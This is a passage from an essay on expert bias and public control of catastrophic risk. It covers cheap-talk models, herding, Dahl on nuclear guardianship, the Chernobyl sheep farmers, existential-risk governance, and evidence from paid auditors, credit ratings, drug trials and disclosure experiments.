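When the bias is below about 0.29, the public does better to let the expert decide, because an expert who makes the decision acts on everything they know. The economist Wouter Dessein established a more general version of this result in 2002. The case for delegation therefore depends on how large the bias is, not just on whether it exists. The model takes *b* as given, so its size has to be measured, for example through field experiments that change who pays an inspector. The example also treats errors in both directions as equally harmful. If a policy that is too lax can cause an irreversible disaster, even a modest bias may make delegation the worse choice.

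### Experts who would die in the same disaster

A common objection is that experts have the best possible reason to be careful if the disaster would kill them too. A pilot whose plane crashes is likely to die with the passengers, and a pandemic that began in a laboratory would also endanger the people who worked there.

Such experts don't want a disaster, as the objection says, but people who all want to avoid one can still accept very different chances of it. Suppose someone gains *G* if a project goes ahead and they survive, and values their own survival at *V*. If the chance of disaster is *p*, going ahead is worthwhile for them when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pV*, or when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *V*). Let *V* be $13 million, close to the value American regulators place on preventing one death.

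- Someone whose shares would rise by $5 million would accept a risk of up to 28%.
- Someone who would gain $50,000 would accept up to 0.4%.
- Someone who would save $500 through cheaper goods would accept up to 0.004%, or about 1 in 26,000.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's real tolerance. The $13 million figure comes from choices about small risks, and most people would want far more than $5 million to accept a 28% chance of death. The formula also treats every dollar as equally valuable and leaves out concern for family or strangers. These simplifications make the 28% figure too high. Ignoring rivals has the opposite effect, because an expert who expects a rival to build the same thing anyway will count only the risk their own decision adds, and may approve a project they would stop if they could stop everyone.

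The first person's limit on acceptable risk is still about seventy times the second's, although both would die in the same event. Sharing the danger aligns people's tolerances only if they share the gains too. An expert who stands to gain a lot may report the risk honestly and still recommend something the public would refuse. Many specialists don't even share the danger. For example, the people who design chemical plants seldom live next to them.

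### Reputation, selection and motivated reasoning

An expert with no money at stake still has a reputation to protect. In 1990, the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained why this can lead capable people to repeat each other's mistakes. They were writing about investment managers, but their reasoning applies to any experts whom outsiders judge partly by comparison with their peers.

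Here is a simple numerical version. A technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Half of the experts are able and half are not, and no expert knows which they are. Able experts all read the evidence the same way and are right 80% of the time. The others might as well toss a coin. Two experts report in turn, and later the truth comes out. Observers who assume that both reported honestly would put these probabilities on the second expert being able:

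| Second expert's report | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Differed from the first | 53% | 13% |

Able experts tend to agree, so a disagreement suggests that at least one expert is not able. Suppose the first expert has called the technology safe and the second sees signs of danger. The two readings cancel out, so the second expert thinks danger and safety equally likely. Speaking up would give the second expert an average rating of 33%, while agreeing would give 56%. Even if observers learned to ignore agreement, agreeing would leave the rating at 50%, which is still higher than the rating for speaking up.

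A lone dissenter can hope for vindication when the truth comes out soon, but with rare disasters it may never come out during the dissenter's career. Observers can then judge experts only by whether they agree with each other, and in this example they would give 60% to an expert who agreed and 33% to one who differed.

A profession can also come to favour one view without anyone changing their mind. People who think nuclear power is a mistake seldom become nuclear engineers, and those who do may not be promoted. Kwak similarly argues that no federal bank regulator before 2010 had consumer protection as its main task, so people who wanted to protect consumers from banks rarely applied to work at one. A survey of such a field would show near-unanimity, which an outsider could easily mistake for independent agreement among many experts.

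Motivated reasoning affects specialists after they have joined a field. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. In experiments in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the file of a lawsuit, assigned them to one side and paid them for accurately predicting the judge's award. Each side still made predictions that favoured its own case. The gap between the two sides was much smaller among people who read the file before learning which side they were on. Estimates of rare disasters leave plenty of room for justifications that seem reasonable, since a record without disasters is consistent with very different levels of risk.

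### Experts who gain from alarm

All of these pressures can also lead experts to exaggerate. An expert whose job exists because of a hazard gets a larger budget and a more prominent career if the hazard is larger. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials seek bigger budgets and know more than the legislature about what their work requires. An agency that guards against a danger would then have both the motive and the means to overstate it.

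In 1961 the American armed services' estimates of Soviet missiles matched their budget interests. The official estimate in June was that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Air Force, whose own missile and bomber programmes drew support from the threat, dissented, estimating 120 or more. The Army and the Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought there were only a few. By September, after new satellite photographs, the official estimate had fallen to 10 to 25. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this pattern establishes a motive but not a cause, because officers in different services may have honestly read the evidence differently. But anyone who would accept the same pattern as proof that reactor engineers are complacent should also accept it as proof that the services' interests bent their estimates.

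Fear of blame can also make regulators too cautious. An official who approves a harmful drug may face hearings and the families of the dead, but patients harmed by the delay of a good drug never learn that it could have saved them. The official therefore has reason to ask for one more trial, even when the delay will kill more people than it saves. This pressure is weaker for very rare disasters, because the official will probably have retired before one happens.

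Selection works in this direction too. People who join an environmental agency probably have strong views about protecting the environment, according to a passage Kwak quotes, and some critics say environmental groups have captured the US Environmental Protection Agency. Carpenter and Moss accept that this kind of capture is possible, since unions or activists may value safety more than the public does. Scientists who choose to spend their lives studying a particular hazard are also likely to have thought it serious before they started.

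*Law Proofing the Future* describes a cycle in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation, and lists novels, comic books, radio and video games among the things people have panicked about. The list leaves out technologies whose dangers turned out to be real, such as leaded petrol, so it can't show how often alarm is mistaken. But it suggests that an expert who warns of danger will sometimes find an audience regardless of the evidence.

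Because catastrophes are rare, an expert who greatly overstates a small risk, like one who understates it, will probably never be refuted. The expert who overstates it can also credit every year without a catastrophe to the precautions they recommended. In the Crawford-Sobel example, an expert who wants strictness of *r* + 0.1 when the danger is *r* can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. Reassurance from this expert is more informative than a warning, because it narrows the danger to between 0 and 0.3, while a warning means it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

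The direction of an expert's bias depends on their position. Those who build or operate a technology usually gain from going ahead, while those who study or guard against its dangers usually gain from concern about them. The builders tend to have better access to the evidence, which makes their bias harder for outsiders to correct. But exaggerating dangers also harms people, including those who go without a useful drug and those who would have been saved if the same money had been spent on a different precaution.

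### Whether norms and rivals can correct the bias

Professional norms are one reason to expect less distortion than these arguments suggest. Kwak cites the legal scholars Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, who argue that agency staff care less about ideology than about advancing their careers, doing good work and following professional and ethical norms. Carrigan and Coglianese similarly criticize Stigler's theory for leaving out officials who chose public service because they believed in an agency's mission.

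Norms matter in formal models too. In Crawford and Sobel's model, experts can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces an older approach, in which experts can withhold evidence but not falsify it, to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Suppose manufacturers can keep safety tests secret but cannot forge them. Those with the best results will publish, so the public will think worse of those who stay silent. The best of the silent ones then have a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst has anything to hide. This reasoning holds only if the public knows which tests took place. An expert who can run ten tests and mention three is under much less pressure to disclose bad results, which is a good argument for making experts register tests before they run them.

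Norms against lying do less to counter the other influences. An inspector who sincerely sees a plant the way its engineers do has broken no rule, and neither has a scientist who demands stronger evidence for conclusions they dislike.

Koppl's remedy is to let experts with different opinions compete and new experts enter freely. Rivals with opposite biases can tell the public more than either could alone. Suppose one expert wants strictness of *r* − 0.1, another wants *r* + 0.1, and each may give only one of two verdicts. Together they can credibly tell the public whether the danger is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, or above 0.8. The public's typical error falls from 0.18 with one expert to 0.14 with both. Rivals who share the same training and reputational worries would add much less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

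Competition among experts can also increase bias if the party under review chooses the expert. Before the financial crisis, American banks had some choice of federal regulator, and regulators depended on fees from the institutions they supervised. Kwak describes the Office of Thrift Supervision as perhaps the worst offender, an agency that seemed to attract fee-paying "customers" by promising lax regulation. It let one lender, IndyMac, backdate new capital, which made the bank look sounder than it was.

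In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes competition of this kind for AI. Government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers, and developers who opted in would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Much would depend on whether the government could recognise a lenient certifier before a disaster happened, and was willing to revoke that certifier's authorisation.

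## The case that the acceptable risk is for the public to decide

Better incentives would make experts' estimates more trustworthy, but even a perfect estimate doesn't settle how much risk is worth running. Robert Dahl thought this was a good reason not to leave the most dangerous technologies to specialists, and nuclear weapons were his main example.

Dahl was pessimistic at first. In a 1953 essay, partly reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), he wrote that secrecy had given a handful of people control over atomic energy, and that the public might be unable to understand the choices even without secrecy. He thought traditional theories of democracy had no rational answer to this. He offered his own answer in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and condensed it into a lecture in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (1985).

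### Dahl's argument against guardianship

Dahl began by making the strongest case he could for guardianship. The argument is that modern policy is so complex that rulers need moral understanding of what the public good is, technical knowledge of how to achieve it, and virtue, by which he meant the will to pursue that good ahead of their own interests. Most citizens lack the knowledge, so power should go to a minority trained to have all three. Plato, Confucius and Lenin defended versions of this idea. Dahl refused to dismiss it merely because dictators had abused it, since they had abused democratic ideals too. He thought nuclear weapons were the most favourable example for guardianship, because few policies are as complex and none could harm as many people.

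Dahl's reply began with moral understanding. Nuclear policymakers must decide whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether a country may risk one to deter an enemy, when it may use the weapons and against which targets, and whether surrender would ever be better than fighting on. Physicists and generals know a great deal about warheads, but their training doesn't make them better judges of whether to destroy an enemy's cities after losing one's own. Dahl suspected that it might even dull their moral sense. America's Catholic bishops had condemned such retaliation in 1983, and he observed that even their harshest critics accepted that the choice was partly moral.

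A defender of guardianship can answer that the country should look for people with both moral and technical knowledge, but Dahl doubted that there were any. Expertise is narrow, and no discipline combines the two across the whole of policy. He proposed that anyone who claimed otherwise should state their policies in a dozen fields and let experts in each field examine them.

He added that experts' technical judgements often rest on hunches about how the world works. American planners, for instance, decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. As critics had predicted, the Soviet Union did the same, which made arms control harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. This shows that official experts make serious mistakes, but not that the public would have made fewer. Some of the critics, such as the physicist Herbert York,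 were weapons specialists themselves.

Dahl doubted that guardians would remain virtuous, citing Lord Acton's maxim that power tends to corrupt. Voters can take back authority they have delegated, but they could remove guardians only by revolution. Authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century often claimed to be guardians of the common good. Subordinates told the rulers what they wanted to hear, and nobody found a satisfactory way to select good guardians or dismiss bad ones.

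This part of the argument is against outright rule by an elite, which few defenders of delegation want. It is much weaker against an aviation regulator whose powers a legislature can withdraw. The argument about moral understanding is harder to answer, because it applies to any agency that decides for itself how safe is safe enough, even one the public could easily abolish.

Dahl also thought that people who govern themselves learn from their mistakes. That is a good reason to let a town run its own schools, but it hardly applies to a risk of annihilation, because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

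### Why honest experts would not settle the question

Dahl asked his audience to compare two defence strategies. The first offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill almost everyone in the United States. The second makes war considerably more likely, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population.

Suppose that honest, unpaid experts all agree that the chance of war is 5% under the first strategy and 30% under the second. On average, the first would kill 5% of the population and the second 7.5%. Someone who wants the fewest expected deaths should therefore choose the first, while someone who cares most about the country surviving in some form should choose the second. More research on missiles won't resolve this disagreement, and neither will paying the experts differently or publishing their shareholdings. Dahl's argument would be almost as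 strong if experts had nothing to gain, whereas the argument about incentives would be much weaker.

Dahl held that taking part in making the laws one lives under is a fundamental freedom. On this view, the public loses something when an expert decides for it, even if the expert chooses exactly as the public would have. The earlier model of biased advice, in which the public did better to let the expert decide whenever the bias was small, leaves out this loss because it counts only how close the policy comes to what the public wants.

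The philosopher Jason Brennan gives this freedom much less weight in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that voters who decide incompetently wrong everyone who has to live with the result, just as jurors who ignore the evidence wrong the defendant. His argument is a problem for Dahl because values and facts are hard to separate in practice. A person who believes that a power reactor can explode like an atomic bomb is poorly placed to say what chance of a real accident they would accept. Dahl later suggested, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), choosing perhaps a thousand citizens by lot and letting them study a single issue for a year.

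Another difficulty comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Dahl cited. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain option. When the psychologists described the same outcomes as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, most people chose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones, and Dahl concluded that experts have no special skill at such choices. But the result is also a problem for his own side, because if people's tolerance for risk depends on the wording, whoever writes the question has a good deal of influence over the answer.

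Britain has tried to make the choice more visible to the public. Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1987 that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so in 1988, and proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the risk of death for people living near a new nuclear power station. Publication allowed people outside the regulator to see the limit and object to it, although specialists still chose it.

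### What the sheep farmers knew

The people exposed to a hazard sometimes also know facts that the specialists don't. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. Officials said the caesium would have no significant effect, but on 20 June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales. They said the ban would last three weeks. Restrictions soon covered about 9,000 farms and a fifth of the country's sheep (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*).

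The three-week forecast came from a simple calculation. Samples of Cumbrian lamb contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, against a legal limit of 1,000. Lambs excrete about half of their caesium every 12 days, so after three weeks the level should have fallen to about 450. This assumed that the lambs would eat no more caesium. The scientists expected the soil to lock it away, as the lowland clays they had studied do. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, caesium stays available to plant roots, so the grass took it up and the sheep kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. It lifted the last restrictions in June 2012.

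The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed Cumbrian farmers during the crisis. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) describes an experiment in which scientists spread the mineral bentonite on hillside plots to see whether it would keep caesium out of the sheep. They fenced the sheep in so they could compare the plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs until the contamination fell, although hill farms didn't have enough grass to feed them.

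Wynne found that the scientists lost credibility more by sounding certain and then not admitting their mistake than by being wrong. Many farmers came to suspect a conspiracy. Some also wondered whether the caesium had really come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire had spread contamination over much the same area in 1957. The question was reasonable because, according to Nisbet, earlier measurements of radioactivity existed for the coast but not for the nearby hills.

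Still, scientists eventually identified the error about the soil, and the farmers could correct only the handling of sheep and land. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical review of a book containing Wynne's study, accepts that the scientists should have listened to the farmers about the fences. But the reviewer thought the book's case studies mostly showed, unsurprisingly, that local people struggled to understand the science and distrusted experts. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans made a more damaging reply in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They argued that the farmers were experts through experience instead of a degree, so the case supports consulting a wider range of experts, not giving technical questions to the public at large.

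Collins and Evans seem right about the technical questions. A shopkeeper in London would not have known about the fences either. But regulators can't always tell in advance who has relevant experience, and an open hearing is one way to find out. The later history also suggests that cooperation works better than leaving the matter to either side alone. Nisbet reports that farmers helped to monitor their own sheep and came to trust scientists from a local institute, who were open about their uncertainty. A specialist calculation finally ended the restrictions. Surveys in 2010 and 2011 implied that even people who ate a lot of the lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, well below the reference level of 1.

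### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Specialists' values can also affect how they define the disaster they are trying to prevent. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise this about their own field, existential risk studies, which examines threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines the hope that technology will produce beings with better lives than ours, the view that we should maximise total well-being, and the belief that effects on the far future often matter most.

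The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. It counts a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put the two in the same category. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes this approach. Most people in the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from a few very rich donors. One funder, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI by December 2021.

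They want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of the far future, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to review the field's policy proposals.

Defenders of the field reply that a small group with unusual moral views does no harm by specialising in a neglected problem, since other views dominate nearly everywhere else. This is persuasive if the group only does research, but Cremer and Kemp point out that its members also seek influence over governments and had already shaped a report by the UN Secretary-General.

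In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only people alive today, supports spending much more on prevention, so the main policy conclusions don't depend on the unusual ethics. For example, cutting the chance of a disaster that would kill all 340 million Americans by one in a million saves 340 lives on average, which is worth about $4.4 billion at $13 million a life. This largely answers the complaint about values, but the public would still depend on specialists to say whether a programme cut the risk by one in a million or by much less.

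Some of the 2021 critique is also out of date. Cremer and Kemp complained that leading figures in the field recommended research on safe AI instead of delaying or stopping AI development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations they had named, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

Their claim that democratic procedures make more accurate decisions is also open to dispute. It draws on Lu Hong and Scott Page's argument that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that their theorem is mathematically trivial and has no real bearing on diversity in human groups. Citizens could still have a right to choose which risks they run, even if they were no better than experts at estimating them.

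The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised a similar concern about AI in a 2023 editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?* Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrowly technical approach and called for studying AI as part of the social systems in which people use it. At a workshop reported by Stanford HAI (2024), Lazar treated safety as a goal that depends on values that technical work alone cannot set.

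Other researchers have since tried to narrow the gap between the camps. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds considerable overlap in what they want, despite their different priorities. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that the field cover every harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, and judge each effort on its merits. This would bring more people's concerns into the field, but someone would still have to decide how to trade one harm against another, and at present companies largely do. *Experimental Publics* likens their position to an almost ideal technocracy, but notes that many developers are cautiously inviting public feedback. Companies still make the decision if they are free to ignore that feedback.

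### Decisions in minutes, and decisions in secret

Nuclear weapons are Dahl's main example of the need for public control, and also the hardest case for it. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry makes the most sweeping claim in her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy*. She told Harvard Magazine in *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* that "we have to choose between nuclear weapons and democracy." In her reading, the American constitution required that Congress declare war and that large numbers of citizens be willing to fight it. A president can launch nuclear missiles without either. Scarry counts nine occasions between 1954 and the Nixon presidency when presidents considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war, and says the public knew about only one of them at the time.

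*Bomb Control*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises her for giving little credit to decades of arms control by scientists and officials, and for apparently not using Dahl's work. Another weakness in her history is that nuclear weapons can't fully explain why Congress gave up its power to declare war. Congress has not formally declared war since the 1940s, even for long conventional wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, when it had plenty of time.

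In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), the political scientist Sterre van Buuren agrees that nuclear weapons are incompatible with full democracy, but separates the limits that the weapons themselves impose from those that governments have chosen. Van Buuren considers giving one leader the power to launch largely a choice. The usual reason is that a president may have only minutes to order retaliation before enemy missiles land. But a first strike is much less urgent. In 1985 the United States expected to have two or three days to decide on one if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, long enough to consult a group of legislators. Even retaliation can wait if submarines survive the attack, and India plans on a delayed response. Waiting makes it less certain that anyone with authority will be left to give the order.

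Public control would be limited under any strategy. Nuclear war happens too fast for voters to reverse a launch, and after a full-scale war there may be no elections in which to punish whoever ordered it. The public therefore has real control only through rules set in advance.

The same approach works for civilian hazards. The public can decide beforehand whether to build a reactor and when its operators must shut it down, so nobody has to hold a vote while it is overheating. Those decisions take months or years, which leaves time for public review. In 1976, for example, Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents to review proposed genetic experiments.

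Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because voters can't set sensible rules for something they know nothing about. Van Buuren describes a case in which holding the debate would defeat its purpose. Suppose most citizens want to threaten nuclear retaliation but never carry it out. If they say so openly, enemies may stop believing the threat. Candidates who share this view have to sound like candidates who would launch, so voters can't choose between them.

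Much nuclear secrecy lacks this justification. American nuclear documents take 57 years on average to become public, and officials have used secrecy to hide accidents and understate costs. Van Buuren suggests that governments could limit secrecy to technical details if they accepted a little less certainty about deterrence. The public can also debate what kinds of information to keep secret, and for how long, without seeing the information. But while information is secret, voters have to trust someone else to check it.

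### People who cannot vote

If the public is to decide the acceptable risk, someone has to define who belongs to the public. Even if every American and every Russian voted on a nuclear war between their countries, only about 6% of humanity would have had a say, as van Buuren notes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*. The Cumbrian farmers had no vote in the Soviet Union, whose reactor contaminated their hills. A common principle in democratic theory is that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in it, but no existing electorate includes nearly everyone affected by the largest risks. Treaties help, but each government is free to refuse them.

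People not yet born are worse off still, because no reform could give them a vote. They would lose the most from human extinction, and present voters might accept a higher risk of it in return for benefits in their own lifetimes. In his argument for democracy, Dahl quoted John Stuart Mill's view that people's interests are safe only when they can defend those interests themselves. That is a strong reason to give adults the vote, but it implies that future generations are unprotected even in a democracy.

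One response is to appoint guardians for future people. But future people could neither choose these guardians nor dismiss them, and the guardians could cite the interests of an enormous future population to justify almost anything. Bostrom has argued that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. Cremer and Kemp see democracy as a safeguard against acting on such calculations, since voters are unlikely to agree to their own sacrifice.

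A weaker guardian, with a right to be heard but no power to decide, avoids most of this danger. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 to comment on proposed laws, but did not appoint a successor when his term ended in 2006. Shulman and Thornley would rely mainly on the present generation's interest in its own survival. They argue that a policy based on that interest would be acceptable to voters and would reduce existential risk almost as much as one designed for the far future. If they are right, people alive today who know how large the risk is have enough reason to take most of the precautions their descendants would want.

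## Does being paid by the party under review change what experts report?

Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have to submit yearly reports from auditors they choose and pay. An experiment there gives the clearest measurement of how much this arrangement distorts what experts report, because the researchers sent a second team to measure the same chimneys and drains.

### The Gujarat auditors

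Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the state regulator. The court's safeguards include barring an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator decertify firms that file false reports. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

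In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. They made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
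- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants still under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect a re-check. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

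| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but re-checks showed that 59% did. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more violations at plants under the new system, so the reform attracting more honest auditors can't explain the improvement.

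About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at plants under the old system. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity unless it was far over the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

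The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Many of the auditors had apparently been making up numbers, so the trial is very good evidence that bad incentives can lead to fabrication when nobody checks, but weaker evidence about experts who work carefully and then have to interpret their results.

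### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies are closer to that second kind of expert. They judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds, and competent analysts can reasonably disagree. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the four-year gap to test whether the source of the fee affected the rating in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*.

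They compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances would not explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average after it switched from charging investors to charging issuers. This lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as on bonds likely to bring higher fees, which makes a coincidental change in its methods a less likely explanation. But S&P chose when to switch, and the comparison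 doesn't show which agency's ratings were more accurate, so S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying.

A rating agency's owners may also influence its ratings. From 2001 to 2010, two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P to companies in which these two firms had important investments. The difference was larger when the investment was larger or had lasted longer.

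Charging investors doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they want risky, high-yielding bonds to be rated better than they deserve. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Having experts paid by the people they are supposed to protect therefore helps only if those people want accurate reports.

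### Company-funded medical research

Medicine has far more evidence, since drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined the results of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For harmful side effects the ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers and had a wide interval (0.64 to 2.93), so it is weak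 evidence either way. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for overall conclusions.

Ordinary measures of bias did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies assigned patients randomly and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and they more often reported adequate blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. An auditor who checked only whether a sponsored trial had followed the rules would probably have missed the problem.

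Comparing company-funded trials with other trials has a weakness, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they expect a drug to work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For instance, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's manufacturer, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

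Across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over the alternatives was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its manufacturer was involved, or about half the average advantage. The age and sex of the patients, the dose and other recorded features of the trials explained little of the difference. The main cause seems to be that companies didn't publish disappointing results. Oostrom estimates that publishing the missing trials would remove between 50% and 90% of the effect, though the calculation relies on strong assumptions about what those trials found. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other rules and norms changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

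Oostrom's result may not hold for medicine as a whole. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant effect of commercial funding overall. The studies that looked only at whether a company had provided money found no exaggeration, but those that looked at whether the company was likely to have influenced the trial found that benefits were exaggerated by about 12% (3% to 21%). If this difference is real, the source of the money matters less than whether the funder can also influence the design, analysis or reporting.

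In a larger project, some of the same researchers have collected data on 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reports a preliminary estimate, based on about a fifth of those trials, that commercially funded trials exaggerate benefits by about 10%.

Experts on catastrophic risk seldom run trials of the disaster itself, so their work is more like a systematic review, in which researchers assess existing studies. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, found that reviewers with a financial conflict of interest more often reached favourable conclusions, but it was uncertain whether their numerical results also differed. The same pattern would be worrying in a safety report, because officials and the public are much more likely to read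 the conclusion than the calculations.

### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, partly because it is easy and requires nobody to give anything up. Its supporters hope that people who know about a conflict will discount the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used jars of coins to test whether they do.

One experiment divided 146 students into advisers, who could handle jars of coins, and estimators, who saw the jars only briefly and from a distance before guessing their value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The advisers suggested about $16 on average when they had no conflict, $20 when they had a hidden one, and $24 when the estimator knew about it. Estimators discounted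 the advice after disclosure, but by less than the advisers had added, so their guesses were worse than if they had not known about the conflict.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Some may have expected the estimator to discount their advice and raised it to compensate. Others may have felt free to mislead because they had given a warning. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Moore said the participants "felt less responsibility to provide unbiased advice, not more." The same researchers found support for both explanations in further experiments, described in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

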